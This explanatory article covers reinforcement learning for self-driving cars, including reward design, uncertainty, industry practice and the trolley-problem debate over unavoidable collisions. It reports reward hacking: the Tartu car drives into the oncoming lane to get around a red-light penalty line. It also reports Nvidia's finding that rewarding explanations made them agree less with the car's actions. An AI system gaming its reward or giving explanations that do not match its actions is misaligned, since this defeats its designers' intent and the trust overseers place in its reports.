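# Ethical choices in reinforcement learning for self-driving cars: rewards, unavoidable collisions and public policy

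## How a self-driving car learns to make decisions

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. Several times a second, it chooses the car's next movement using measurements from cameras and, in many designs, from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to produce this software without writing a rule for each traffic situation. Engineers let a program drive, nearly always in simulation, score what happens, and adjust the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent.

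Engineers call the formula behind the scores the reward function. It assigns a number to each thing the car should seek or avoid, such as progress along the route, a jolt to the passengers, or a collision. Many of these numbers are engineering settings, but the numbers for collisions and lost time together also determine how much danger the car will impose to arrive sooner.

### States, actions and rewards

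RL is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) lists its five standard parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A driving system from the University of Tartu provides a concrete example (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*). The researchers trained it in a simulator with a map of the Estonian city of Tartu, where they hope eventually to run it on a real car.

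A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian and the colour of the traffic lights. An action is something the car can do next. Ten times a second, the Tartu car selects one of seven levels of acceleration and braking and one of thirteen steering angles. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. For example, braking almost always slows the car on a dry road, but sometimes makes it slide on ice. Engineers seldom write these probabilities down, because the simulator generates experience that reflects them. The Tartu simulator, for instance, assigns each vehicle a random amount of tyre grip, so the same command can have different results. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens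 next.

The reward function assigns a number to each step. In the Tartu system, reaching a waypoint on the route adds 0.25, and hitting another vehicle subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a coefficient that the designers set. The group used a C of 1 in its tests, so a collision at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) subtracts 2 units, the reward for eight waypoints. Waypoints are about five seconds apart on average, so reaching eight takes about forty seconds of normal driving. The collision also ends the drive, so the car loses any reward it would have received afterwards.

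The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. With it one can write down the return, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The return is the sum of the reward at this step, the next reward multiplied by γ, the one after that multiplied by γ twice, and so on. If γ is 0.99, a reward 69 steps ahead, or about seven seconds of driving at ten steps a second, counts half as much as one now. Since chance affects what happens, RL maximises the expected return, which is the average over all the ways events might unfold, weighted by their probability.

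Training produces a driving policy, the learned rule that turns what the car observes into what it does. (Researchers say simply "policy"; the longer term keeps it apart from public policy, the choices that governments make through law and regulation.) In symbols it is π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The value function then measures how good a situation is for a car with that driving policy:

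V(s) = E[G | s, π]

This reads: the return to expect on average, starting from state s and following π from there on.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) includes maps of the value function learned by its system, Gigaflow. The value fell where a car rounded a sharp corner at higher speed. Near another vehicle travelling at 36 km/h, the low-value area for a stationary car was directly in front of that vehicle. As the car's own speed rose, this area shifted to behind the other vehicle. The maps show expected reward, and danger appears on them only because the reward function penalizes collisions.

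The driving policy and the value function improve together. The program drives, and the training algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return the value function had predicted. It makes actions that did better than predicted more probable and actions that did worse less probable, and it corrects the predictions. The reward function is the only standard for what counts as better. This training takes a lot of practice, and one of the two Tartu models went through the equivalent of 630 years of driving.

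A self-driving car can be penalized for crashing even when its reward function includes no crash penalty, because a crash can end the run and forfeit all future reward. This happened in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded a simulated car with 5T² per step, where T is the throttle setting between 0 and 1. The size of the penalty depended on the discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts. At full throttle and with the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a crash lost the car 5 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 500 units of reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, it would have lost 100. Anyone judging a design therefore has reason to check the discount factor, which looks like a technical convenience but can act as a collision penalty. The method worked moderately well on one-tenth-scale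 cars, which avoided a head-on collision in 60% of ten trials, compared with 10% for a conventional planner.

### Acting without knowing the state

An MDP assumes that the car knows what state it is in, but a car on the road does not. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, explains that sensors have limited range and accuracy, objects hide other objects, and the scene has changed by the time the computer has processed a reading. Roff concludes that the more likely model for a self-driving car is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the car cannot see the true state and acts on probabilities inferred from its sensors. The hidden part of the state can also include what a pedestrian is about to do, which no sensor measures. A POMDP adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation given the true state.

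The car's probabilities for the possible states make up its belief. The term is technical and implies nothing about a mind. When an observation o comes in, Bayes' rule updates the belief b:

new b(s) = P(o | s) × b(s) ÷ P(o)

The new probability of a state is its old probability, multiplied by the probability of the observation in that state and divided by the overall probability of the observation. A full POMDP also updates the belief using the transition probabilities, because the world changes between observations. The belief summarizes everything relevant in the car's history, so a driving policy can map beliefs to actions without a record of every past measurement.

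Exact calculation of this kind quickly becomes intractable, and Roff notes that engineers use approximations instead. Many learned systems never compute an explicit belief. Li and Okhrin give their network a memory of recent observations, which can provide much the same information. Gigaflow's simulator gives each car the positions and speeds of its neighbours but not their destinations or driving styles, so training favours a policy that copes with unpredictable drivers. This is practical, but without an explicit belief, an investigator reviewing the car's behaviour cannot look up the probability it gave to a pedestrian stepping out. That makes it harder to tell whether a bad decision came from a bad estimate or a badly chosen reward.

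### A pedestrian at the kerb

An example with invented numbers shows how a self-driving car updates its estimate of what a pedestrian will do. The car approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb and, from the general scene, estimates a 0.10 probability that the pedestrian will step out. Its cameras then pick up a cue, such as a shift of weight towards the road. Of the people who step out, 60% show this cue, as do 20% of those who stay. Out of 100 such pedestrians, 10 will step out, 6 of whom show the cue, and 90 will stay, 18 of whom show it. Of the 24 who show the cue, 6 step out, so the probability rises to 6 ÷ 24, or 0.25.

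The car can keep its speed or slow down. The pedestrian steps out with probability 0.25, and a car that has kept its speed then hits them half the time, so the probability of a collision is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Slowing removes the danger but loses 5 units of reward because the trip takes longer. If the penalty for a collision is K, keeping speed has an expected penalty of 0.125 × K, which equals the 5 units lost by slowing when K is 40. Raising the collision penalty used in training from 30 to 50 therefore changes the car's choice from keeping its speed to slowing down.

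Both cars have the same sensors and the same belief, and both driving policies are optimal. They differ only in the collision penalty, which a person chose. More training would not make them behave alike, because training only moves each car closer to the best behaviour under its own penalty. The figure of 40 matters only relative to the other rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten would leave the behaviour unchanged. Each car's behaviour depends on whether the designer set the collision penalty above or below eight times the penalty for slowing down.

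Better perception helps, but the car's response still depends on the collision penalty. Without looking for the cue, the car would put the probability of a pedestrian stepping out at 0.10, and the threshold for slowing would be 100 units. If it looks and finds no cue, the probability drops to about 0.05 (4 in 76) and the threshold rises to 190. With a penalty of 50, the car therefore slows for the 24 pedestrians who show the cue but not for the other 76. Four of those 76 step out, and it hits two. With a penalty of 200, it would slow for all 100 pedestrians and hit none, but every journey would be slower. Real streets are far safer than this example, but the same kind of calculation applies. A designer who chooses a penalty of 50 accepts those two collisions in advance, even if nobody has calculated them.

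The example simplifies in at least two ways that matter ethically. It gives every collision the same penalty, regardless of who is hurt and how badly. It also lets enough saved time outweigh any amount of risk, which constrained RL prevents by keeping risk under a separate limit. Several published reward functions that use a single collision penalty set it at levels that few people would defend.

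Real training runs also show that a car's driving depends on the penalty for collisions. To fill their simulator with varied traffic, Sisask and colleagues drew the collision coefficient C at random between 0 and 1 for each simulated car and fed it to the network as an input. Some of the simulated drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignore collisions. The same network produces all of these drivers, and its behaviour varies with the coefficients it receives.

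Their results also show what happens to rules that the reward leaves out or states badly. They set no penalty for driving through a stop line, because most such lines in Tartu require drivers only to give way. On a standard benchmark, the car accordingly stopped at stop signs only when other traffic gave it a reason to. The group watched 117 recorded violations. In 62% of them there was nobody to give way to, but in 14% the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Red lights did carry a penalty, which applied when the car crossed a line drawn over its own lane. In some cases the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning high-scoring behaviour that defeats the purpose of the score, and it accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the group inspected. (Most of the rest came from a mismatch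 between the simulator's definition of a violation and the benchmark's.)

### How developers use reinforcement learning now

Older self-driving systems ran separate programs for perception, prediction and planning in sequence, with many hand-written rules. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, trace the industry's move towards end-to-end systems, in which a trained network turns raw sensor input directly into driving actions. These systems rarely rely on RL alone. Developers typically start with imitation, then add RL and, in several cases, a separate check on the result.

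In imitation learning, engineers train a network on recordings of human driving until it reproduces what the driver did. This requires no reward function. The method is central to Tesla's supervised driving system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a body of safety evidence in support of exemptions from European rules, describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, the vice-president responsible for the software, says ordinary driving is full of "mini-trolley problems", small choices between imperfect options, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to get round a puddle. He says human data teaches the network values that match people's own.

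Human drivers trade risk against time, and a network that copies them learns that trade-off without anyone having stated it. Someone also has to decide which recordings count as high-quality driving. One of the exemptions Tesla requests would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic, and nobody can tell from the recordings alone whether that is good sense or a common bad habit. These choices matter more if one network serves many makes of car, because the same learned trade-off would then apply in all of them. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, describes that ambition in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

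PlusAI, which develops driverless trucks, starts its system with more than 7 million miles of expert driving. Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for adding RL, which is that training mainly on human data tends to reproduce human driving, and the company wants something safer. Road data also contains few examples of the rare conflicts that matter most. In simulation, the company can make 60% of the vehicles change lanes at once and let the truck practise.

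Nvidia has published the most detailed account of the second stage. Its *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a network that writes a short explanation of the traffic scene and then plans a path for the next six seconds. Nvidia first trained it by imitation on 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. In the RL stage, the algorithm samples several outputs for the same scene, scores each one, and adjusts the network to favour those that score above the group's average. A penalty discourages large departures from the imitation-trained version, so RL adjusts the habits learned from human drivers without replacing them.

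The scores cover the quality of the explanation, whether the planned movement agrees with it, and the path itself. For the path, the reward combines distance from what the human driver did, a yes-or-no term for collision, and a measure of jerkiness. After imitation alone, the network's plans led to a close encounter with another road user in 6.9% of cases. RL with rewards only for explanation and agreement reduced this to 6.2%, and adding the safety reward reduced it to 3.7%, while the average distance from the human path hardly changed (1.92 against 1.94 metres). In an intermediate experiment, Nvidia rewarded only good explanations. The explanations improved, but their agreement with the car's movements fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

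Something similar may have happened to a successor, Alpamayo 1.5, whose RL reward has the same components. It scored 33.7 percentage points below a comparison model with the same underlying network on a test of whether driving models can answer questions about cause and effect in traffic. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which introduced the test, names the reward for agreement between explanation and action as a probable cause. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the pattern that abilities the reward does not measure can decay.

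Developers other than Nvidia also use imitation followed by RL. *WorldRFT*, a paper by Yang, Lu and colleagues that researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto co-wrote, describes a planner that uses RL for fine-tuning. The newsletter writer kashyap7x reports that another system went through both stages and then drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without human intervention.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also trains its driving software by reinforcement learning. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the software practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. A second trained network, the Critic, helps to evaluate the software's driving and searches records of real journeys for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the software on them and tests the result in simulation before release. The company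 once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover.

Some researchers train driving policies without human data. In self-play, every simulated vehicle runs the policy being trained, so the traffic improves along with the learner. Gigaflow, from a group at Apple, drove 1.6 billion kilometres this way and then beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. It averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulated traffic. However, cars trained only with each other can develop their own customs, which matters for safety because pedestrians have to guess what a car will do next. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn of "effective but alien driving conventions" that do not suit human road users,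 and they add a small amount of human driving data to correct this.

### Checks on the learned driving policy, and what remains undisclosed

Some self-driving systems check the learned driving policy's choices before the vehicle acts on them. PlusAI's planner proposes several paths, and a layer called Guardrails screens them with collision checks and other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. Waymo has an onboard layer with a similar role. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as itself AI-based and as using techniques that include RL, although the limits it enforces, from physics and traffic law, are firm. Waymo presents this layer as something that sets it apart from its rivals. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company, in an interview about the same post, warned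 that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models make things up and a car on the road cannot start over.

Developers say little about the rewards they use. Waymo lists what its Critic grades, including safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort, but does not give the weights. PlusAI says it rewards "safe, steady progress". Tesla refers to a "continuous probabilistic optimization" of the car's path but does not say what this favours. Nvidia gives the formula for its path reward, with the weights as symbols. Even without numbers, the formula shows that a scrape against a parked van counts the same as a blow to a cyclist, because the collision term is yes-or-no. The Tartu group publishes every number, but its software does not yet carry passengers. Public pressure can make developers somewhat more open. Jones (2025), in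 *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, connects Waymo's 2025 post with several deadly incidents involving pets. That post described the system's architecture but omitted the reward weights.

These accounts therefore don't show how a commercial system weighs a collision against a minute's delay, or whether that weighting changes with the severity of the injury or with who is hurt. Waymo may have no single figure to publish, because a trained Critic's standards can lie in millions of learned parameters and in the examples people chose for its training. An outsider could still estimate the trade-off, as in the pedestrian example, by measuring how much delay the car accepts to avoid a given risk.

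A checking layer that rejects any path leading to a collision works as long as at least one path passes. When every path fails, the car must still do something, and neither Waymo nor PlusAI explains in these posts how the car would choose.

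## Whether unavoidable collisions pose a real design problem

In an unavoidable collision, every manoeuvre the car can still make ends in a crash, but the car may be able to affect how hard it hits, and sometimes whom. For more than a decade, philosophers and engineers have argued, on both moral and technical grounds, about whether designers must decide in advance what the car should do. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that how to program cars for accidents has dominated discussion of the ethics of these vehicles, ahead of questions such as who is responsible for a crash and what happens to the drivers they replace.

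### The trolley problem and the tunnel problem

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram, or trolley, who can either let it hit five workers or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may steer it away, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to supply organs to five others, although the numbers are the same. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, follows the philosophers Judith Thomson and Frances Kamm in using "the trolley problem" for the puzzle of explaining such differences. In writing about cars, the name usually means the driver's dilemma itself.

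Jason Millar adapted the dilemma to self-driving cars in 2014. In his tunnel problem, a car with one passenger is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide, because an engineer who sets the car's response in advance makes the choice on the passenger's behalf.

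*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defines a trolley case as one in which the car must take one of two actions whose outcomes are known in advance. Each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither satisfies the interests of all of them. Much of the dispute is about the assumption that the outcomes are known.

### Roff's case against the comparison

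Roff expects self-driving cars to work as POMDPs and bases an objection on this. The person at the trolley's controls makes one decision and knows its result, whereas a car makes a sequence of uncertain decisions, and each new observation can change the next one. Starting to brake for a pedestrian does not commit the car to hitting anyone, because half a second later the pedestrian may have jumped clear.

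Roff argues that engineers teaching such a car to handle a trolley case would have to model many variations of it and put the car through them hundreds or perhaps thousands of times, with many wrong attempts. Roff mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. Even after such training, a learned system generalises from large numbers of similar experiences, and a trolley case is by nature an outlier.

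This practical obstacle has shrunk since 2018. Simulated crashes cost very little, and developers such as PlusAI already use simulators to practise rare conflicts. A narrower worry about outliers remains, because engineers can generate ten thousand tunnel cases only from their own assumptions about how children, walls and tyres behave in the last second before a crash.

Training also needs a score for each outcome, so someone must first decide which outcomes are better. As Roff writes, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". Philosophers have not agreed on a moral code in more than two thousand years. Someone already convinced of a moral theory faces no dilemma, since a person who counts lives will save the larger group and one who forbids killing will refuse to kill regardless of the numbers. Roff does not trust ordinary intuitions either, because people choose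 inconsistently even between simple gambles. Surveys measure what people think, which may differ from what morality requires.

The lack of an agreed answer is a serious difficulty, but the designer still has to give one, because RL produces some behaviour in an unavoidable collision whatever the reward function contains. Nvidia's yes-or-no collision term, for example, has the same value for every option when all of them end in a crash. Other parts of the reward, such as smoothness or closeness to a human driver's path, then determine the choice, though nobody intended them as a way of choosing between victims. The Tartu formula subtracts more for a faster impact, so it would tend to favour braking. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) makes the general point that a car will react somehow, whether its programmers planned the reaction or it follows implicitly from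 how they set up the controls.

### What thought experiments can contribute

The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends trolley cases as a way to isolate and stress-test assumptions, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Lin also argues that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to get the answer right and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome. Roff accepts that the cases isolate intuitions but denies that this makes them suitable for every purpose. Lin's point about time is harder to dismiss. Davnall (2019) otherwise criticizes the trolley comparison in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, but agrees that the usual grounds for leniency disappear when the decision is made in a design meeting and applies to every car built to that design.

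Several critics accept that designers must plan for collisions and object only to the trolley problem as a model. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, start from the premise that cars need programming for collisions that are highly likely or unavoidable. They argue that trolley cases leave out risk and the questions of legal and moral responsibility that follow every real crash. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, made a similar argument about risk in the same year and proposed replacing the trolley problem with risk management, which multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability. Nyholm also reports Kamm's and Antti Kauppinen's point that the people on the trolley tracks are all equally innocent, but on a real road one person may have caused the danger by reckless behaviour, and it may be fair for that person to bear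 more of the risk.

Johannes Himmelreich, also a philosopher, calls extreme situations "a distraction" and thinks the hard questions arise in mundane ones, such as how to approach a pedestrian crossing. In Keeling's summary, Himmelreich's technical argument is that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face the dilemma, while one moving fast enough to face it probably lacks the control to carry out a choice. Himmelreich also notes that trolley cases can be handled with explicit rules, whereas engineers now favour neural networks, which have no such rules.

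Keeling replies that trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened. The ideal gas law describes a nonexistent gas whose particles take up no space, but it predicts the behaviour of many real gases well. Similarly, an idealised dilemma can help to identify which features of an action matter morally. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the motorcycle kill the people in the crowd, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person but deflecting the motorcycle away from the crowd. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram the motorcyclist. Keeling considers this too demanding and concludes that something else also matters, such as the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

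Designers can use the motorcyclist example to find a fault in an RL reward function before any training. With enough training, a car whose reward function counted only deaths would learn to ram the motorcyclist.

Keeling handles uncertainty with the same kind of calculation as in the example of the pedestrian at the kerb, weighting the moral value of each possible outcome by its probability. Sensors and prediction supply the probabilities. Trolley cases are relevant only to the moral values, which someone has to settle whether or not the outcomes are certain.

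Keeling concedes that trolley cases cannot provide a procedure for the car to follow during a crash. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed such a procedure, in which the car chooses the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance of survival, but the car would need to know how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, similarly objects to using moral dilemmas to validate decision-making algorithms. *The New Trolley Problem*, a later defence of trolley cases, supports the more modest use that Keeling recommends, which is to inform discussions between engineers, philosophers and others during design.

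Davnall doubts that anyone can settle the values first and add the risks afterwards, and borrows an example from Barbara Fried. Building a sports stadium carries a small risk that a worker will die. Few people would say a stadium is worth a life, yet cities build them, and the argument is over how much to spend on safety. Reward functions raise the same difficulty. Hardly anyone would approve of killing a pedestrian to save forty seconds, or any other amount of time. But if the collision penalty were so large that no time saved could outweigh it, the car would stay parked, because every journey carries some risk. Trolley cases can therefore help a designer see what the reward function should distinguish, but they are a poor guide to how large the rewards and penalties should be.

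### When a collision becomes inevitable

In 2004, the roboticists Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama defined an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot will eventually hit something, whatever it does next. The state includes speed as well as position. Eight metres from a wall, a car moving at walking pace is safe, while a car doing 100 km/h is probably already in an inevitable collision state. A car that can only brake needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration, so it will hit any obstacle closer than that. If the car can also steer, engineers have to rule out every possible swerve as well before calling a collision inevitable.

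A car that never faced an unavoidable collision would never have to choose whom to hit. In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported that David Twohig, an expert who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth because, in theory, a self-driving car could never be unable to prevent an accident. The French motoring site added a doubtful "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

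Twohig's claim fails when other people do something the car cannot foresee or escape. Keeling describes a bus swerving into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. A car waiting in a queue may be unable to avoid a driver who hits it from behind. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) reports that self-driving cars still hit people, including a child whom a Waymo vehicle struck in January 2026.

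A designer could nearly eliminate unavoidable collisions by assuming the worst of everyone, but the car would then have to crawl past every pedestrian in case one leapt into the road. To make a car usable, designers have to assume some limit on what other people will do, such as how suddenly a pedestrian can set off, and accept the collisions that happen when someone exceeds it. Like the collision penalty, this limit trades other people's safety against time.

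### Braking or swerving

Even when a collision is inevitable, there may be little to decide. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, said in 2016 that the answer is almost always to "slam on the brakes". Davnall quotes this remark and explains the physics behind it.

A rolling tyre grips the road up to a certain force, beyond which it slides and grips less. Braking and steering both use this grip, so a swerving car has less left for braking and any collision happens at a higher speed. If the car exceeds the limit, it skids. A skidding car is harder for other people to avoid, and it may spin and take the impact on its side, where it protects its occupants poorly. In crash data that Davnall cites, a driver's risk of death in an impact at 40 mph (64 km/h) was 17% from the front and 85% from the side.

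An idealised calculation supports Davnall for town driving, but suggests that on fast roads steering may avoid some collisions that braking cannot. If the tyres can accelerate the car by at most 8 m/s² in any direction, a plausible figure for a dry road, moving two metres sideways and straightening up takes at least one second at any speed. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres in that second, more than the 12.1 metres it needs to stop. At 100 km/h it needs 27.8 metres to swerve but 48.2 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears 35 metres ahead at that speed, the car cannot stop in time, but it could in principle steer into an empty lane.

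Davnall's claim covers only cases in which swerving would also lead to a collision. In those cases, braking is still better even at high speed. If there are people 35 metres ahead in both lanes, a car that brakes fully from 100 km/h hits the people in its own lane at about 52 km/h. A car that changes lanes first has only seven metres left to brake and hits the people in the other lane at more than 90 km/h.

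Davnall also argues that the car would have too little information to justify a swerve. Its sensors cannot detect whether a pedestrian is drunk or has a criminal record, and finding out would require constant surveillance of everyone near a road. Even counting people is unreliable. The sensors view a crowd from the side, so people in front hide those behind, and a car that swerves towards one visible person could hit three.

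This argument is weaker when the person at risk from a swerve is the car's own passenger. The car can detect that its passenger is wearing a seat belt, and it has a crumple zone, while a child in the road has no such protection. The commonly quoted risk of death for a pedestrian hit at 40 mph is 80%, which Davnall calls a simplification, compared with 17% for a driver in a frontal impact. If the car were certain to hit the wall squarely, swerving in the tunnel problem would therefore probably be less deadly than hitting the child, contrary to Millar's assumption that the wall kills the passenger. Swerving could be the deadlier option if the car spun into the wall. Braking in a straight line avoids the risk of a spin but leaves most of the remaining risk with the child, so in such cases the braking rule favours the passenger, even though it doesn't mention anyone's identity.

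Davnall limits the firm conclusion to single-vehicle accidents. If a truck is coming head-on, braking does little to soften the impact, and mounting a low kerb may be safer. If a tarpaulin blows into the road while a truck is following closely, an emergency stop may cause a worse collision than driving into the tarpaulin. Davnall still thinks an emergency stop is worth considering as a general policy in such cases, but calls the justification incomplete.

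Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues on moral grounds for a rule similar to Davnall's, that cars should not swerve to avoid what is in their path if doing so would put other people at risk, even if it is right to divert the trolley. Lawlor's use of trolley-style reasoning supports Lin and Keeling's view that such reasoning can be useful. Davnall's argument rests on tyre grip and missing information and Lawlor's on who is responsible for what, so their agreement gives a designer more confidence in braking as a default.

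### How often a car would have to choose

A car faces a real choice between victims only if the collision is inevitable, at least two possible manoeuvres would endanger different people, and the car detects all this in time. Nobody seems to have measured how often these conditions occur together. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* repeats Samuel Schwartz's illustration that if people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, as some estimates suggest, even one case per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 cases a year. That rate is hypothetical, but an event that is extremely rare for any one car could still happen several times a day worldwide.

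Self-driving cars have not yet driven far enough to give a good estimate. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. At Schwartz's rate, cars would have to drive sixty times that far to meet one case on average. If a fleet drove 200 million miles without meeting a case, we could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one in 67 million miles. At that upper limit, there could still be about 180,000 cases a year across all the world's driving. So a developer's report that its cars have never faced the dilemma is weak evidence that they never will.

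### Speed and distance before the emergency

Speed before an emergency often matters more than anything the car does during it. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 8 metres in front of a car that can brake at 8 m/s². The speed at impact, v, follows from

v² = v₀² − 2ad

where v₀ is the starting speed, a the deceleration and d the distance. For a car doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), v² is 192.9 − 128, or 64.9, so it hits the pedestrian at 8.1 m/s, about 29 km/h. A car doing 40 km/h stops after 7.7 metres, 30 centimetres short of the pedestrian. The collision becomes inevitable, for a car that only brakes, at just under 41 km/h.

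The example assumes that the brakes act instantly. If detection and brake pressure take 0.2 seconds, the car doing 40 km/h travels 2.2 metres before it starts to slow, and it hits the pedestrian at about 20 km/h. It would have to be doing about 35 km/h to stop in time. Smaller reductions in speed help too, because a pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with impact speed. Davnall cites a study in which the risk at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

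Driving past 100 metres of parked vans takes 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h and 9 seconds at 40 km/h. In the version with instant brakes, driving at the lower speed prevents the collision, so the car never has to choose whom to hit. This supports Himmelreich's emphasis on mundane driving. It also means that designers can usually protect pedestrians better by changing how the car approaches parked vans than by refining what it does in the last half-second.

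The lower speed removes this dilemma but moves the moral choice earlier. The designer still has to decide whether a small reduction in the risk to pedestrians is worth 1.8 seconds of the passengers' time. The car will lose that time on every such street, although pedestrians will step out on very few of them. Choosing the car's distance from the vans raises the same issue, because moving away from them gives a hidden pedestrian more room but an oncoming cyclist less. Krügel argues that self-driving cars distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that designers cannot avoid the ethical questions this raises by using simple heuristics such as "hitting the brakes".

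In RL, the collision penalty also affects the driving that leads up to a crash. Training lowers the value assigned to situations that often end in collisions, such as passing parked vans at 50 km/h, and so makes the car less likely to enter them. Simulated unavoidable collisions are therefore useful in training even if the car never encounters one on the road.

For the same reason, a designer should be careful about treating unavoidable collisions as blameless. A car doing 50 km/h cannot stop in time once the pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead, but if the designer waived the penalty in such cases, the driving policy would lose its incentive to slow down for the van.

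## How much a collision should cost in the reward function

A designer who penalizes every collision still has to choose the size of the penalty. Only its size relative to the other rewards matters, so it determines how a collision is weighed against progress, comfort and obeying the law. In the Tartu tests by Sisask and colleagues, the penalty was 2 units for a collision at 36 km/h, 1 for crossing a red light and 0.01 for each tenth of a second of harsh braking or cornering. A collision at that speed therefore counted as much as crossing two red lights or 20 seconds of harsh braking. The group may never have compared these directly, but the training algorithm used those ratios.

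Ranking the goals instead of adding them up doesn't avoid the problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a design that ranks its goals strictly by importance. Each goal needs a threshold for "good enough", which someone has to tune by hand. Without a safety threshold, the car would stay parked, as it would with an unlimited collision penalty.

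### Crashing halfway or staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021, revised 2022), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined how researchers had weighed collisions against other outcomes. They collected 19 papers on RL for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the return in two simple cases, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

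The cause is usually a collision penalty that is too small compared with the reward for driving. In a 2019 paper, Jianyu Chen and colleagues gave the car up to 5 units every tenth of a second for its speed and subtracted 10 for a collision, which is as much as the car could gain in a fifth of a second. On a 125-metre route, crashing halfway scored 601.5 and staying parked scored −50. The reward function in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, now a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 unit per metre of progress. As Knox and colleagues read its formula, it subtracted 0.00002 units for wrecking the car completely, equal to the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

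One of the seven functions was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by the standards of real roads. They also had to assume route lengths and speeds that some papers left out. But some margins were as wide as 601.5 to −50, so different assumptions would be unlikely to reverse many of the results.

### The indifference point

The two functions that passed this test could still be far too lenient, so Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher. The crash rate at which the two options score equally is the reward function's indifference point. If p is the proportion of trips that end safely, and G is the return, the indifference point is where

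G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

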